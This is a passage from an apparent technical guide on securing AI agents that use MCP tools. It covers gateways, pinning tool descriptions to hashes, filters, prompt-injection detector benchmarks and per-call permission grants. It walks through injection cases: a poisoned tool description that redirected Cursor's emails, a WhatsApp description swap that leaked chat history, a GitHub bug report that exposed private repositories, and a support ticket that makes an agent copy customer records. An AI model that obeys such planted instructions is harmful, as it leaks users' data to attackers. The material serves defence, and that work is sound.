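Complete mediation was hard to achieve even in a system designed for it. An earlier version of the paper reported that the gateway covered all 123 routes from agents to the system, but Son has withdrawn that claim. A new count found 59 routes. Of these, 43 pass through the gateway, ten need no check because they only read system information or touch no protected resource, and six reach protected resources without a check. All six are in the interface for ordinary programs, while the sealed environment and the MCP tools are fully covered. A company whose agent runs on a standard operating system,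 with a browser and a command line, would probably find it harder even to list the routes.

A gateway that receives every call still has to decide which ones to block. Son tested the complete system on 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous. It stopped 30 of the dangerous calls and wrongly blocked nine of the 64 harmless ones (14%). The system used a language model to judge each call, and without it the remaining rules stopped only ten dangerous calls. The language model took about a third of a second per call, compared with 11 millionths of a second for everything else, and limited the gateway to roughly three calls a second. The test is small and Son labeled the calls, so the rates may not carry over to other systems.

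### What existing products cover

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares 49 kinds of attack with 13 existing defences. It divides MCP systems into six layers: the model, the host, the client, the server with its tools, the network connection, and the registries and supply chains through which people obtain servers. It assigns each attack to the earliest layer that could prevent it and names a second layer that could limit the harm if the first failed. The paper judges from each defence's design which attacks that defence could stop, but does not test how often it would succeed.

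They conclude that most products focus on tools, by scanning descriptions or monitoring calls, and leave gaps at the host, the network connection and the supply chain. Some of their figures conflict. In their summary, ToolHive, a product for managing MCP servers, covers every attack at the registry layer, but in their attack-by-attack table it covers none. They write that only one product covers any network attacks, but their summary shows three. The percentages are therefore not much use for choosing a product.

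The evidence for a gap at the host is stronger. Even in the summary, no product covers more than 38% of the attacks there. In the detailed table, none covers control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker redirects the agent's sequence of tool calls. The malicious ticket does this when it turns one lookup into many. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend stronger checks in the host, which has more context than a gateway and can compare a call with what the model was supposed to be doing. But Son's objection applies to those checks, and a separate gateway is harder to skip, so the company would do better to use both.

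Rostamzadeh and colleagues write that products that only separate agents from tools, including the security company Lasso's MCP-Gateway, limit the damage from misuse but do not detect malicious intent. Other products add detection. The MCP-Guard proxy, for instance, combines fixed patterns, a trained classifier and, for uncertain cases, a language model.

In May 2026, in its advice on inspecting each tool's output before passing it on, the NSA said MCP-aware proxies offer only partial mitigation, citing their early stage of development. The protocol's July revision has since removed some practical obstacles, such as sessions and the need to parse every message body. But messages still do not include the reason for a call, and attached files still do not pass through the gateway, so even a mature gateway would be a partial mitigation.

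## Checking tool descriptions before the model reads them

A gateway can first stop an injection when it collects the servers' tool lists, because the tool descriptions enter the model's prompt before the agent opens any tickets. Suppose the support company adds a fifth server, a translation service run by an outside firm. The firm's tool description goes into the same prompt as those for the customer lookup and email tools. If that description contains an injected instruction, the model reads it while working on every ticket, including those that need no translation.

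Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) notes that a server can manipulate a model through its tool descriptions without anyone calling its tools. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an early demonstration. The company, which develops security software for agents, connected the coding assistant Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that offered to add numbers. The adding tool's description contained an instruction about the email tool. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

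The frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study pass tool descriptions on unchecked, and none offers a length limit, a list of permitted descriptions or a comparison with the previous version. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven finished applications for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), and found that five also gave descriptions to the model without any check.

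### A list of approved servers

The simplest control is to check where a tool description comes from rather than examine its text. The gateway connects only to servers that the company has reviewed, so an employee can't just add one found on the internet. The NSA recommends choosing maintained projects, putting their code through the organisation's strictest review and keeping an internal registry of approved servers.

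The weakness of such a list is that the company approves a server once and then uses it for months. According to the NSA, a server that users already trust can often change what it does or which data it accesses without new approval.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers in the public MCP registry change. Of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version by August 2026, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. In 40.6% the change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. Most of these changes are probably harmless, as when a developer rewrites a clumsy sentence. But 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name, and MCP does not notify existing clients of such a change.

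With a list of names alone, the company would keep accepting all 370, so it should also record each server's address and version. The registry doesn't store tool descriptions, so the company can't use it to find out whether a tool has changed. Popularity is not much help in choosing servers either, since Kraishan found only a weak link between a project's GitHub stars and the absence of serious weaknesses.

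### Scanning for patterns

A pattern scanner searches each tool description for signs of an injected instruction. Shaikh and Montaruli built one with three checks. They ran it on the descriptions from their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. They counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected (of 45) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 125) |
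|---|---|---|
| Wording that resembles an instruction | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

The wording check made every detection, and the other two checks added only false alarms. In some of the 25 scenarios that the scanner missed, the injected instruction was outside the description, for example in a tool's result, which a gateway has to scan separately. In others, it was in the description but didn't match the patterns. The attacks all came from a fixed list, but an attacker who can obtain the scanner can test a description before publishing it, so the detection rate against a determined attacker is probably lower.

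Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mention another tool on the same server. For example, a file server may have separate tools for text and images, and a helpful description of the text tool directs the model to the image tool for images. A poisoned description can direct the model to another tool in a sentence of the same form, and a pattern can't determine whether following it would do harm.

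A gateway knows which server each tool came from, so it could allow a tool's description to refer to other tools on the same server and flag references to tools on other servers. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes a scanner with such a check. The check could catch the adding tool, whose description referred to an email tool on someone else's server.

The scanner's usefulness also depends on how many descriptions are poisoned, and estimates vary. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified only six suspicious cases in the registry mcp.so, and one merely instructed the model to call a tool that marks an email as handled.

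Suppose that 1 description in 1,000 is poisoned and that the scanner's detection and false-alarm rates hold in general. Among 100,000 descriptions, the scanner flags 44 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 7,200 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 160 is real. If 5.5% of descriptions are poisoned, about one alarm in four is real.

One in 160 is unworkable for someone who has to screen a whole registry, but the support company can tolerate it because a false alarm requires one review of the tool, not a review of every call. If the agent has 30 tools, the company can expect about two false alarms, and an administrator can read both descriptions in a few minutes.

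### Pinning a description to its hash

A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing a single letter of the text changes the code. When the company approves the translation tool, the gateway stores a hash of its name, description and input schema. Whenever the server sends its tool list again, the gateway recalculates the hash. If the result differs, the gateway removes the tool from the list and flags the two versions for an administrator to compare.

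The gateway should hash each tool separately. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to return different lists to callers with different permissions, so a hash of the whole list could change even when no tool had. The gateway also shouldn't wait for the server to send a change notification, because a malicious server won't send one.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that pinning would have stopped. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server whose tool offered a random fact of the day. The user saw a harmless description of the tool and approved it. The second time the malicious server started, it sent a different description that included an instruction about how to send WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's chat history to the attacker through WhatsApp. Some applications at the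 time showed users the initial description but did not alert them when it changed.

The attack worked without anyone calling the malicious tool, so isolating its server would not have helped. A gateway that had stored a hash of the original description would have found the mismatch on the second start and withheld the new description before the model read it.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs attacked an agent without using a malicious server. The attacker sent the victim a WhatsApp message containing an injected instruction, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. The tool descriptions had not changed since the user approved them, so every hash would have matched. The malicious support ticket is the same kind of attack, and checking descriptions does not stop either one. The researchers found this attack somewhat harder to carry out than the one with a malicious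 server, and they suggest that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions.

A hash also can't show whether the description was safe when it was approved. If the translation tool's description is already poisoned at approval, the gateway will pin the poisoned version. Scanning and a careful reading therefore have to come before pinning.

The hash also doesn't cover the server's code, which can change while the description stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) tested this by repeating the same calls to a set of tools for up to 77 days. It found seven tools whose behaviour had drifted. In one case, the drift reached the highest possible value after 55 days while the version pin showed no change. *ProbeID* proposes checking a tool's identity by its answers to test calls. In a simulation of servers that turn malicious, this reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to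 1.7%, but with one setting, the check accepted four of the seven real changes. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients disable a tool, or switch to a safer one, when it deviates from its description.

Pinning creates some work for the company, because honest developers edit their descriptions too. If administrators have to approve every corrected typo, they may start approving changes without reading them. Showing them only the altered words would help.

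*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed registry descriptions for 89 days, found that re-checking only servers that have changed before misses too many changes on other servers. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and regularly re-checking everything. A gateway can do this with little extra work, since the tool lists already pass through it.

### Two tools with the same name

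The translation server could also offer a tool called `lookup_customer`. MCP does not require tool names to be registered centrally, and the specification recommends only that they be unique within one server. When a gateway merges five tool lists into one, the model may receive two tools with the same name, or the software may silently drop one of them. The NSA warns that attackers can use such collisions to replace a legitimate tool with their own.

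Fourteen of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool. Pydantic AI rejects duplicate tool names, which stopped these attacks in 250 tests before the model received anything.

A gateway can refuse a new tool whose name is already taken, or it can add a prefix to every tool name, as in `translate.lookup_customer`. The specification suggests prefixes, which let two honest servers both offer a tool called `search`. The company should choose the prefixes itself, because two servers can give themselves the same name.

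Neither method helps against a tool whose name is similar, but not identical, to another tool's. They also would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the fact-of-the-day tool had a distinct name and its description changed how the agent used someone else's tool.

### Labels such as "read-only"

Servers can attach annotations that label their tools as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or able to reach outside systems. Because the server writes these labels, a malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and an access rule that allows every read-only tool without further checks would then allow it. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A Model Context Protocol blog post about annotations calls them hints and advises developers to rely for actual guarantees on network controls,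 sandboxes or other mechanisms that work even if the server's labels are false.

Honest servers can also omit annotations or get them wrong. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools, of which only 325 had any annotations. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated what would happen if every host asked the user before running any tool not labelled as safe. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits. In 5.4% of the pairs, the tool would still run without approval because its developer had labelled it read-only or non-destructive. The figure rose to at least 10.6% when they included destructive tools that their automatic search had missed.

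A gateway can use a tool's label to add a check but should not use it to remove one. If the gateway requires approval for every call to a tool labelled destructive, a tool wrongly given that label causes only unnecessary approval requests.

A call can be unsafe even when the tool's label is accurate. The support company's `lookup_customer` is correctly labeled read-only, but a hijacked agent would use it to copy 40,000 records.

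### The dispute over who should check

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, and the organisations rejected all five.

The maintainers of MCP's developer kit answered a report about tool descriptions that change after approval by writing that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". LangChain, which makes a popular framework, replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it and is the wrong place for validation. It closed a second report, about missing checks on tool inputs, as intended behaviour. Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control an MCP server, and that the documentation of its AutoGen framework describes servers as trusted. The company deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside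 servers as they would any other outside service, and promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

The argument that servers are trusted works well for servers on the user's own machine, but less well for remote ones. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* points out that a malicious server on the user's machine can already run any code. Checking its description would therefore protect very little. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their malicious server this way, so the argument applies to their set-up. Remote servers send the same kind of descriptions but run elsewhere. The translation firm has no access to the support company's computers, but a poisoned description could give it some. Trusting a remote server also means trusting every later change to it, including a move to another host.

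LangChain's objection to scanning is reasonable, because a scanner that misses more than half of a fixed list of attacks and flags 7% of harmless tools would be a poor default for a library with more than 100 million downloads a month. Its objection to hash comparison is weaker, because that check involves no guesswork. Shaikh and Montaruli argue that frameworks could add it with almost no slowdown. However, someone would still have to decide whether to accept a changed description, and a library has no administrator to make that decision.

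The developer kit's maintainers are right that a warning sent by the attacker is worthless. Unlike checking descriptions, reviewing calls can also stop a harmful call whatever misled the model. However, 32 of the 41 hosts and developer kits that Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step by default, and some server developers leave out their own confirmation step because they expect the host to have one. Closed-source applications seem to enforce approval more often. In the 25 open-source applications, approval was not enforced for 60.7% of the pairings of an application with a destructive tool. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the figure to 47.5%.

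Even when users must approve a tool call, they may not see the harmful part. In the WhatsApp attack, the user had to confirm the outgoing message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, with the stolen chat history out of view to the right. Huang and colleagues found in November 2025 that Claude Desktop and Cline still required sideways scrolling to read long inputs.

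Shaikh and Montaruli call the result an "accountability vacuum". That fairly describes the defaults, but 12 of the 16 developer kits in Yao and colleagues' study let developers add an approval step or their own check before each call. Whoever deploys the agent has to do the checking. The support company is better placed to do this than the vendors, because it knows which servers it meant to trust and employs people who can judge a changed description. Vendors could still help by including hash comparison as an option, so that a company without a gateway doesn't have to build it.

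## Filtering the text in tool results and tool calls

The malicious support ticket reaches the agent through the company's own ticket system, whose tool descriptions are accurate and unchanged. The gateway has to read the ticket itself to find the injected instruction. If the gateway misses the instruction and the model follows it, the gateway has another chance to catch the attack when the agent tries to email other customers' records to the attacker.

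A guardrail is an automatic check on text going into or out of a model or tool. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* describes one guardrail that runs after the model requests a tool but before the tool starts, and another that runs after the tool returns its data but before the model reads it.

### Incoming results and outgoing arguments

A gateway can search incoming results for injected instructions. It can also remove private data that the model doesn't need, such as the card number in a customer's record, so that a hijacked agent can't leak it.

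The gateway can also check a tool call's arguments before the tool runs. The NSA recommends checking every argument against a schema and an expected range, and looking for missing fields and excessive sizes. For `lookup_customer`, the gateway could accept only a single five-digit number. That would block a single request for the whole database, but not 40,000 separate requests. The gateway can also search arguments for passwords, access keys and customers' details. For external connections, the NSA suggests data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material in outgoing traffic.

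In the support company's case, it is difficult to detect the attacker's email by searching outgoing emails for personal data, because legitimate replies contain it too. A reply to customer 20871 includes that customer's name and order, and the attacker's email includes the same kinds of data about other people. To tell the two emails apart, the gateway would need rules that depend on where the data came from.

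### How the filters work

The simplest filter searches the text for a pattern, usually written as a regular expression, such as the digits and hyphens of a US Social Security number. agentgateway is an open-source gateway for model and MCP traffic, and its *Regex filters* lists built-in patterns for email addresses, phone numbers, credit cards, and US and Canadian social security numbers. Administrators can add patterns for passwords and access keys. The checks need no outside service, and agentgateway's *About guardrails* gives the delay as under a millisecond per check.

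Many harmless numbers look like card numbers, so agentgateway also calculates the Luhn checksum, which tests whether a card number's last digit fits the others. Only one random number in ten passes. If the support company used 16-digit order numbers, the gateway could still mistake about a tenth of them for card numbers.

Names and street addresses have no fixed format, so they are hard to match with pattern rules. *Content Guard*, a filter in Traefik's gateway, offers either pattern rules or Microsoft's Presidio, which uses named-entity recognition to identify items such as names and places in ordinary text. Injected instructions have no fixed format either, so a pattern rule finds only the phrasings that someone has listed.

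A classifier, which is a small language model trained on examples of injected and harmless text, can catch injections that are not on a list. It reads a tool result and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the gateway flags the result if the score exceeds a threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 such detectors. They could read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, or very roughly 400 to 1,500 words, so a gateway has to split long documents. When an outside provider runs the check, it adds 50 to 200 milliseconds, according to agentgateway's documentation. A ticket that needs five tool results would therefore take up to a second longer.

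A company can also use a second, general-purpose language model as a judge. The gateway gives it the tool result and asks whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. The judge can take the user's request into account, but an MCP gateway normally doesn't have that request, so the host would have to supply it. Each judgement requires another model call. Liu's judges had 7 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the largest detector. In Son's experiment with a kernel-level gateway, the judge took about a third of a second per call. The judge also reads the attacker's text, so an injected instruction might mislead it too.

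A gateway can mark text as untrusted by putting tags around every tool result to show the model that the contents are outside data. It then passes everything on without deciding what to block. This adds almost no overhead and doesn't block legitimate work. David C cites work by Microsoft which found that marking can make injection harder, and adds that even simple XML tags can help. But marking only works if the model treats the tagged text as data, and nothing guarantees that it will.

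Redaction removes part of the text and passes on the rest. Agentgateway can replace a card number with a placeholder that names the type of data, so the model learns that there was a card number but not what it was. Sometimes the agent needs the removed text. For example, a support agent may be unable to reply to a customer if the gateway masks their email address. Redacting a tool call's arguments can also break the call. Arguments are usually in JSON, which separates fields with punctuation, and redacting a match that runs across the punctuation can leave text that other software can't parse. Agentgateway's documentation therefore recommends rejecting such calls instead of masking them.

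### False alarms when attacks are rare

The detection rate is the share of malicious items that a filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. A filter can have a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate but still have very low precision.

Suppose the support agent reads 1,000,000 tool results in a year, of which 100 are malicious, and the filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 attacks and misses 10. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless results.

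**precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%**

About one alarm in 112 is real. If an employee spends three minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes 504 hours, or more than five and a half hours per attack found.

Catching more attacks would barely improve the filter's precision. Even if it caught all 100 at the same false-positive rate, only 1% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the original filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless results.

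As with poisoned tool descriptions, precision also depends on how common attacks are, which the company probably doesn't know. If one result in 100 were malicious, the same filter would have a precision of 48%. A filter may therefore be practical for tickets from a public web form but a nuisance for internal staff notes.

False alarms also accumulate within a ticket. Suppose the filter has a 1% false-positive rate, each ticket needs five tool results, and the false alarms are independent. If the company blocks everything the filter flags, it will stop 4.9% of honest tickets (1 − 0.99⁵).

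### Choosing a threshold and a response

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. On one set of office tasks, Liu found that the PIGuard detector caught nearly three-quarters of injected results at its default threshold but also flagged 20% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results reduced the share of injected results it caught to 2.1%.

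The wording of a judge's instructions has a similar effect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four versions on 10,054 prompts. Detection of indirect injection ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9%. If those rates held for the million tool results, the 93% version would catch 82 more attacks than the 11% version and cause about 175,000 more false alarms, or roughly 2,100 for each additional attack caught.

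Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the gateway does with an alarm. If it blocks the result and an employee has to finish the ticket, at a cost of $5, each additional attack caught costs about $10,700. Most malicious tickets would have failed anyway. If the model follows only 1 in 100, as in the earlier example, the 93% version saves money only when a successful attack would cost the company more than about $1.1 million.

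If the gateway redacts the suspicious passage instead, the agent can often still answer the ticket. If each false alarm then costs 50 cents on average, the break-even point falls to about $110,000 per successful attack. This figure assumes the gateway removes the whole injected instruction. Redaction is easier with patterns than with a classifier that gives one score to a whole ticket, because such a classifier doesn't identify which sentence to remove.

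The gateway can also flag the result, recording the alarm but still passing the text on. This doesn't block legitimate tickets, but it doesn't stop the attack either, because the model still reads the instruction. A flag is more useful if it triggers a stricter rule for the rest of the ticket, such as requiring human approval before the agent sends an email.

Flagging is also a good way to test a filter before relying on it. Agentgateway has an audit mode in which a guardrail records what it finds and lets the text through unchanged. Its documentation recommends starting in audit mode, reviewing what the guardrail flags in real traffic, and adjusting it before turning on enforcement. If the guardrail calls an outside service, that service adds the same delay and costs the same in audit mode as in normal use.

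### Independent tests on agent tasks

Liu's experiment is the most useful for a company choosing a detector, because it used the kind of text that agents read and Liu was not promoting a detector. It used two benchmarks that simulate an agent's work. AgentDojo covers office tasks, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or an attacker, so all the results were known to be harmless. Liu then inserted published attacks into the data, for example in product names that a marketplace seller could write, and ran the same calls again to produce malicious results.

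The table covers eight of the 15 detectors. A detector "stopped" a harmless task if it flagged any of the task's results at its default threshold. For the detection rates, Liu instead set a separate threshold for each detector on each benchmark, so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless items. BIPIA is an older injection benchmark made up of emails, tables and programming answers.

| Detector | Harmless tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks stopped, τ-bench | Detection rate, AgentDojo | Detection rate, τ-bench | Detection rate, BIPIA |
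|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
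| JasperLS | 97.9% | 99.6% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |

Some of these products raise so many false alarms that they would make an agent nearly useless. JasperLS would have stopped almost every task even with no attacker present. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but it flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Tool results are mostly records, lists and short confirmations, unlike the prose in most test collections. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password update.

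The best detectors rarely raised false alarms. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless results, though that is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 0.9%. On τ-bench it flagged 0.7%, which would mean about 7,000 false alarms in a million results. A test of a few hundred results is large enough to identify a terrible detector but too small to show that the false alarm rate is as low as one in 11,000, the rate at which half the alarms would be real.

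Detectors ranked fairly similarly by false-positive rate on the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Their rankings by detection rate were much less consistent, with a correlation of 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and close to last on AgentDojo.

Liu traced PIGuard's high BIPIA score to its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. These contained none of the attacks used in the main test, but their attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. In 2025, Mozilla.ai compared nine open guardrails on BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. A company that relied on that comparison could have chosen a detector that is close to useless for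 some agents.

Training on an attack didn't help PIGuard much when the attack appeared in a new context. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those attacks and 55.8% of those containing the nine that weren't in its training data. Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the attacks that Liu searched for, but it did include tool results with planted instructions, and Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks.

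The judges caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate. Every detector except PIGuard missed most of BIPIA's instructions to do unrelated but harmless tasks. PIGuard caught 93% of them, the next best detector 39%, and the others at most 20%. Missing these instructions matters less to the support company than missing the attacks in AgentDojo and τ-bench, which aimed at harmful actions.

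Simple changes to the input can also reduce false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool results, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labelling τ-bench's tool results correctly reduced Sheltron's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. The support company should therefore test a detector on its own tool results, in the format the gateway will use.

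Guardrails built for other purposes can work poorly against prompt injection. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe according to categories of harmful content. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), it flagged 54% of AgentDojo's injections and blocked 10% of harmless items. An instruction to forward customer records contains nothing violent or obscene, so a content filter may not flag it.

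### Figures from developers

Developers tend to report better results for their own guardrails. *WARD* (2026) introduces a guardrail for web-browsing agents and reports a false-positive rate of about 0.25% over 802 test cases with GPT-4o as the agent. It reports that the smaller version of a rival, WebAgentGuard, had an average false-positive rate of 7.2% and reduced the agent's performance by 5.9%, while the larger version had a rate of 13.1% and reduced performance by 7.9%. The figures for both products come from WARD's developers.

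*LivePI* (2026) tested its own two-layer defence on 123 ordinary agent tasks. The defence sent eight of the 899 tool calls to review and blocked another, so it intervened in 1% of calls and interrupted at most nine tasks (about 7%). The developers had written seven custom rules for their own test environments, so another company might need to do similar work to get similar results.

*ToolSafe* (2026) also promotes its own guardrail, but its criticism of existing ones agrees with Liu's results. Most existing guardrails recognised unsafe tool calls well when the user had made a malicious request, but did much worse when prompt injection caused the calls. Many also judged harmless calls to be unsafe if an injected instruction appeared earlier in the conversation. For the support agent, a single malicious ticket could lead the guardrail to block harmless calls for as long as the ticket stays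 in the prompt.

### Attackers who adapt

All these detection rates come from attacks that the testers fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that such tests overstate how well defences protect against attackers who adapt to them. Liu therefore describes the rates as upper bounds.

The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker, so the company gets the same number of false alarms however well attackers adapt. If adaptation halved the detection rate in the earlier example to 45%, the company would still have 9,999 false alarms but would miss 55 attacks instead of 10.

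Some attacks also give a filter very little to detect, such as the false claims of permission in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests.

### Two agencies on filtering

David C distrusts products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also advises developers to be wary of deny-lists, which block content that matches known attacks, because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. Five months later, the NSA recommended scanning tool outputs for disallowed keywords, checking their length and trying to detect injected instructions. It also advises treating each output as untrusted, even from a component the company has already vetted.

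Both can be right, because a filter can be worth running without being safe to rely on. David C does not object to making attacks harder, and he recommends looking for vendors who understand how their products reduce the risk. But he wants developers to put more effort into fixed rules that limit what a system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model. The NSA doesn't treat filtering as a complete defence either.

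Several of the NSA's checks avoid David C's objection because they don't need to recognise an attack. A length limit is one example. A keyword list is better suited to finding the company's own secrets than to finding attacks, because the company knows what its access keys look like but not how an attacker will phrase an instruction.

Scanning for attack phrases is the weakest of these checks. It also causes false alarms, because an honest customer may well write "please ignore my last message". Still, it takes less than a millisecond and may stop careless attackers, so it makes sense as a first step before a slower classifier. The danger is that a company will trust the filter and leave the agent's broad credential in place.

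### What agentgateway checks by default

Even a good filter misses prompt injections in tool results if the gateway doesn't apply it to them. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, guardrails in version 1.5 checked tool results and arguments only if an administrator turned this on, and only pattern rules supported it. The *Release notes* for version 1.6 list no change to that default. Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* reports that version 1.7.0, released on 27 October 2026, made the guardrails check tool outputs by default. The project's current documentation confirms that a guardrail on requests to a model now checks the developer's instructions, the messages and the tool results by default.

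These guardrails run on traffic between the host and the model provider, not on MCP messages. They can therefore check text in the prompt that never passed through an MCP gateway, such as text the host added from a PDF an employee attached. For this to work, the company has to send the host's model traffic through agentgateway as well.

The guardrails still ignore tool arguments by default. To block a harmful call, an administrator has to have the arguments checked in the model's response, where the call first appears. The host sends the whole conversation back to the model after each tool call, so the arguments appear in a request only after the tool has run. A guardrail on requests would find the stolen records after the agent had already emailed them. A guardrail on responses can't check the arguments if the host streams responses, which means receiving them piece by piece as the model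 writes. By default, agentgateway does not check streamed responses, and the optional checks for them cover only ordinary message text.

The alternative is to check the call on its way to the MCP server. agentgateway (2026) describes using Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as a guardrail for MCP traffic. The toolkit can allow, deny or change a message, refer it to a person, or issue a warning. For instance, it can remove personal data from a tool result before the agent receives it.

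## Allowing, denying or asking before each tool call

If the filter misses the malicious ticket and the model follows its instructions, the agent's next call looks up another customer. Answering a ticket never requires a second customer's record, so a gateway with a rule about which calls may run can stop that call without recognising the attack. Under such a rule, the gateway allows a call, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides.

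### One key for every repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows what can happen without such a rule. The researchers connected an agent to GitHub's MCP server and gave it the credential of a demonstration account, which had several private code repositories and a public one where anyone could report a bug. Posing as an attacker, they filed a bug report containing an injected instruction, then asked the agent to look at the open reports, as a user might. The agent read the planted report, fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. The leaked data included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

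The demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, and newer models are harder to fool. But none of the tools was malicious, and GitHub's server worked as designed. The damage was so large because the credential gave the agent more access than it needed to read the bug reports, which required only read access to one repository. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a classic GitHub token with full repository access lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access.

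Invariant Labs suggests limiting the agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has opened the public repository, the gateway blocks calls to any other repository, so the attack fails when the agent first tries to read a private one. This rule became harder to apply in July 2026, when MCP dropped sessions. A gateway now needs another way to group an agent's calls, such as a separate credential for each task.

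In December 2025, GitHub (2025) let users turn on individual tools by name. It also added a lockdown mode that restricts text from untrusted contributors in public repositories. An agent with only the tools for reading files and bug reports could still have read the private repositories, but it couldn't have opened the pull request.

### What a grant has to match

Under deny by default, the gateway refuses every call unless a stated permission allows it. That permission is a grant, a record that ties a caller to an operation, a resource and a period of validity. Ting Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, a separate study from the detector tests described earlier, gives a rule of this kind:

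**allow a call only if an active grant matches its caller, operation, resource, scope and time**

Suppose the support agent has a grant to read record 20871 until 3 p.m. The gateway checks five things:

- **Caller.** The access token has to belong to the support agent. Another agent can't use the grant.
- **Operation.** The grant names `lookup_customer`, so a call to any other tool fails.
- **Resource.** A lookup of record 20872 fails. The system has to work out for itself which record the call would open, because the caller's own description of it may be false.
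- **Scope.** The grant covers reading, so an attempt to change the record fails.
- **Time.** The same lookup fails at 4 p.m., or earlier if someone has revoked the grant.

All five have to match the same grant. Permission to read one record and permission to change another do not combine to allow changing the first.

A server needs to check whether a caller has been granted access to a record, as well as who owns it. The support agent owns none of the customers' records but still has to read some of them. In Ting Liu's tests, a server that checked only ownership rejected a caller who had permission to read someone else's note.

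The gateway has to apply the rule to every call. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. The NSA notes that MCP has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection begins, so the company has to store those permissions in the gateway or the servers.

### Why persuasive text cannot create a grant

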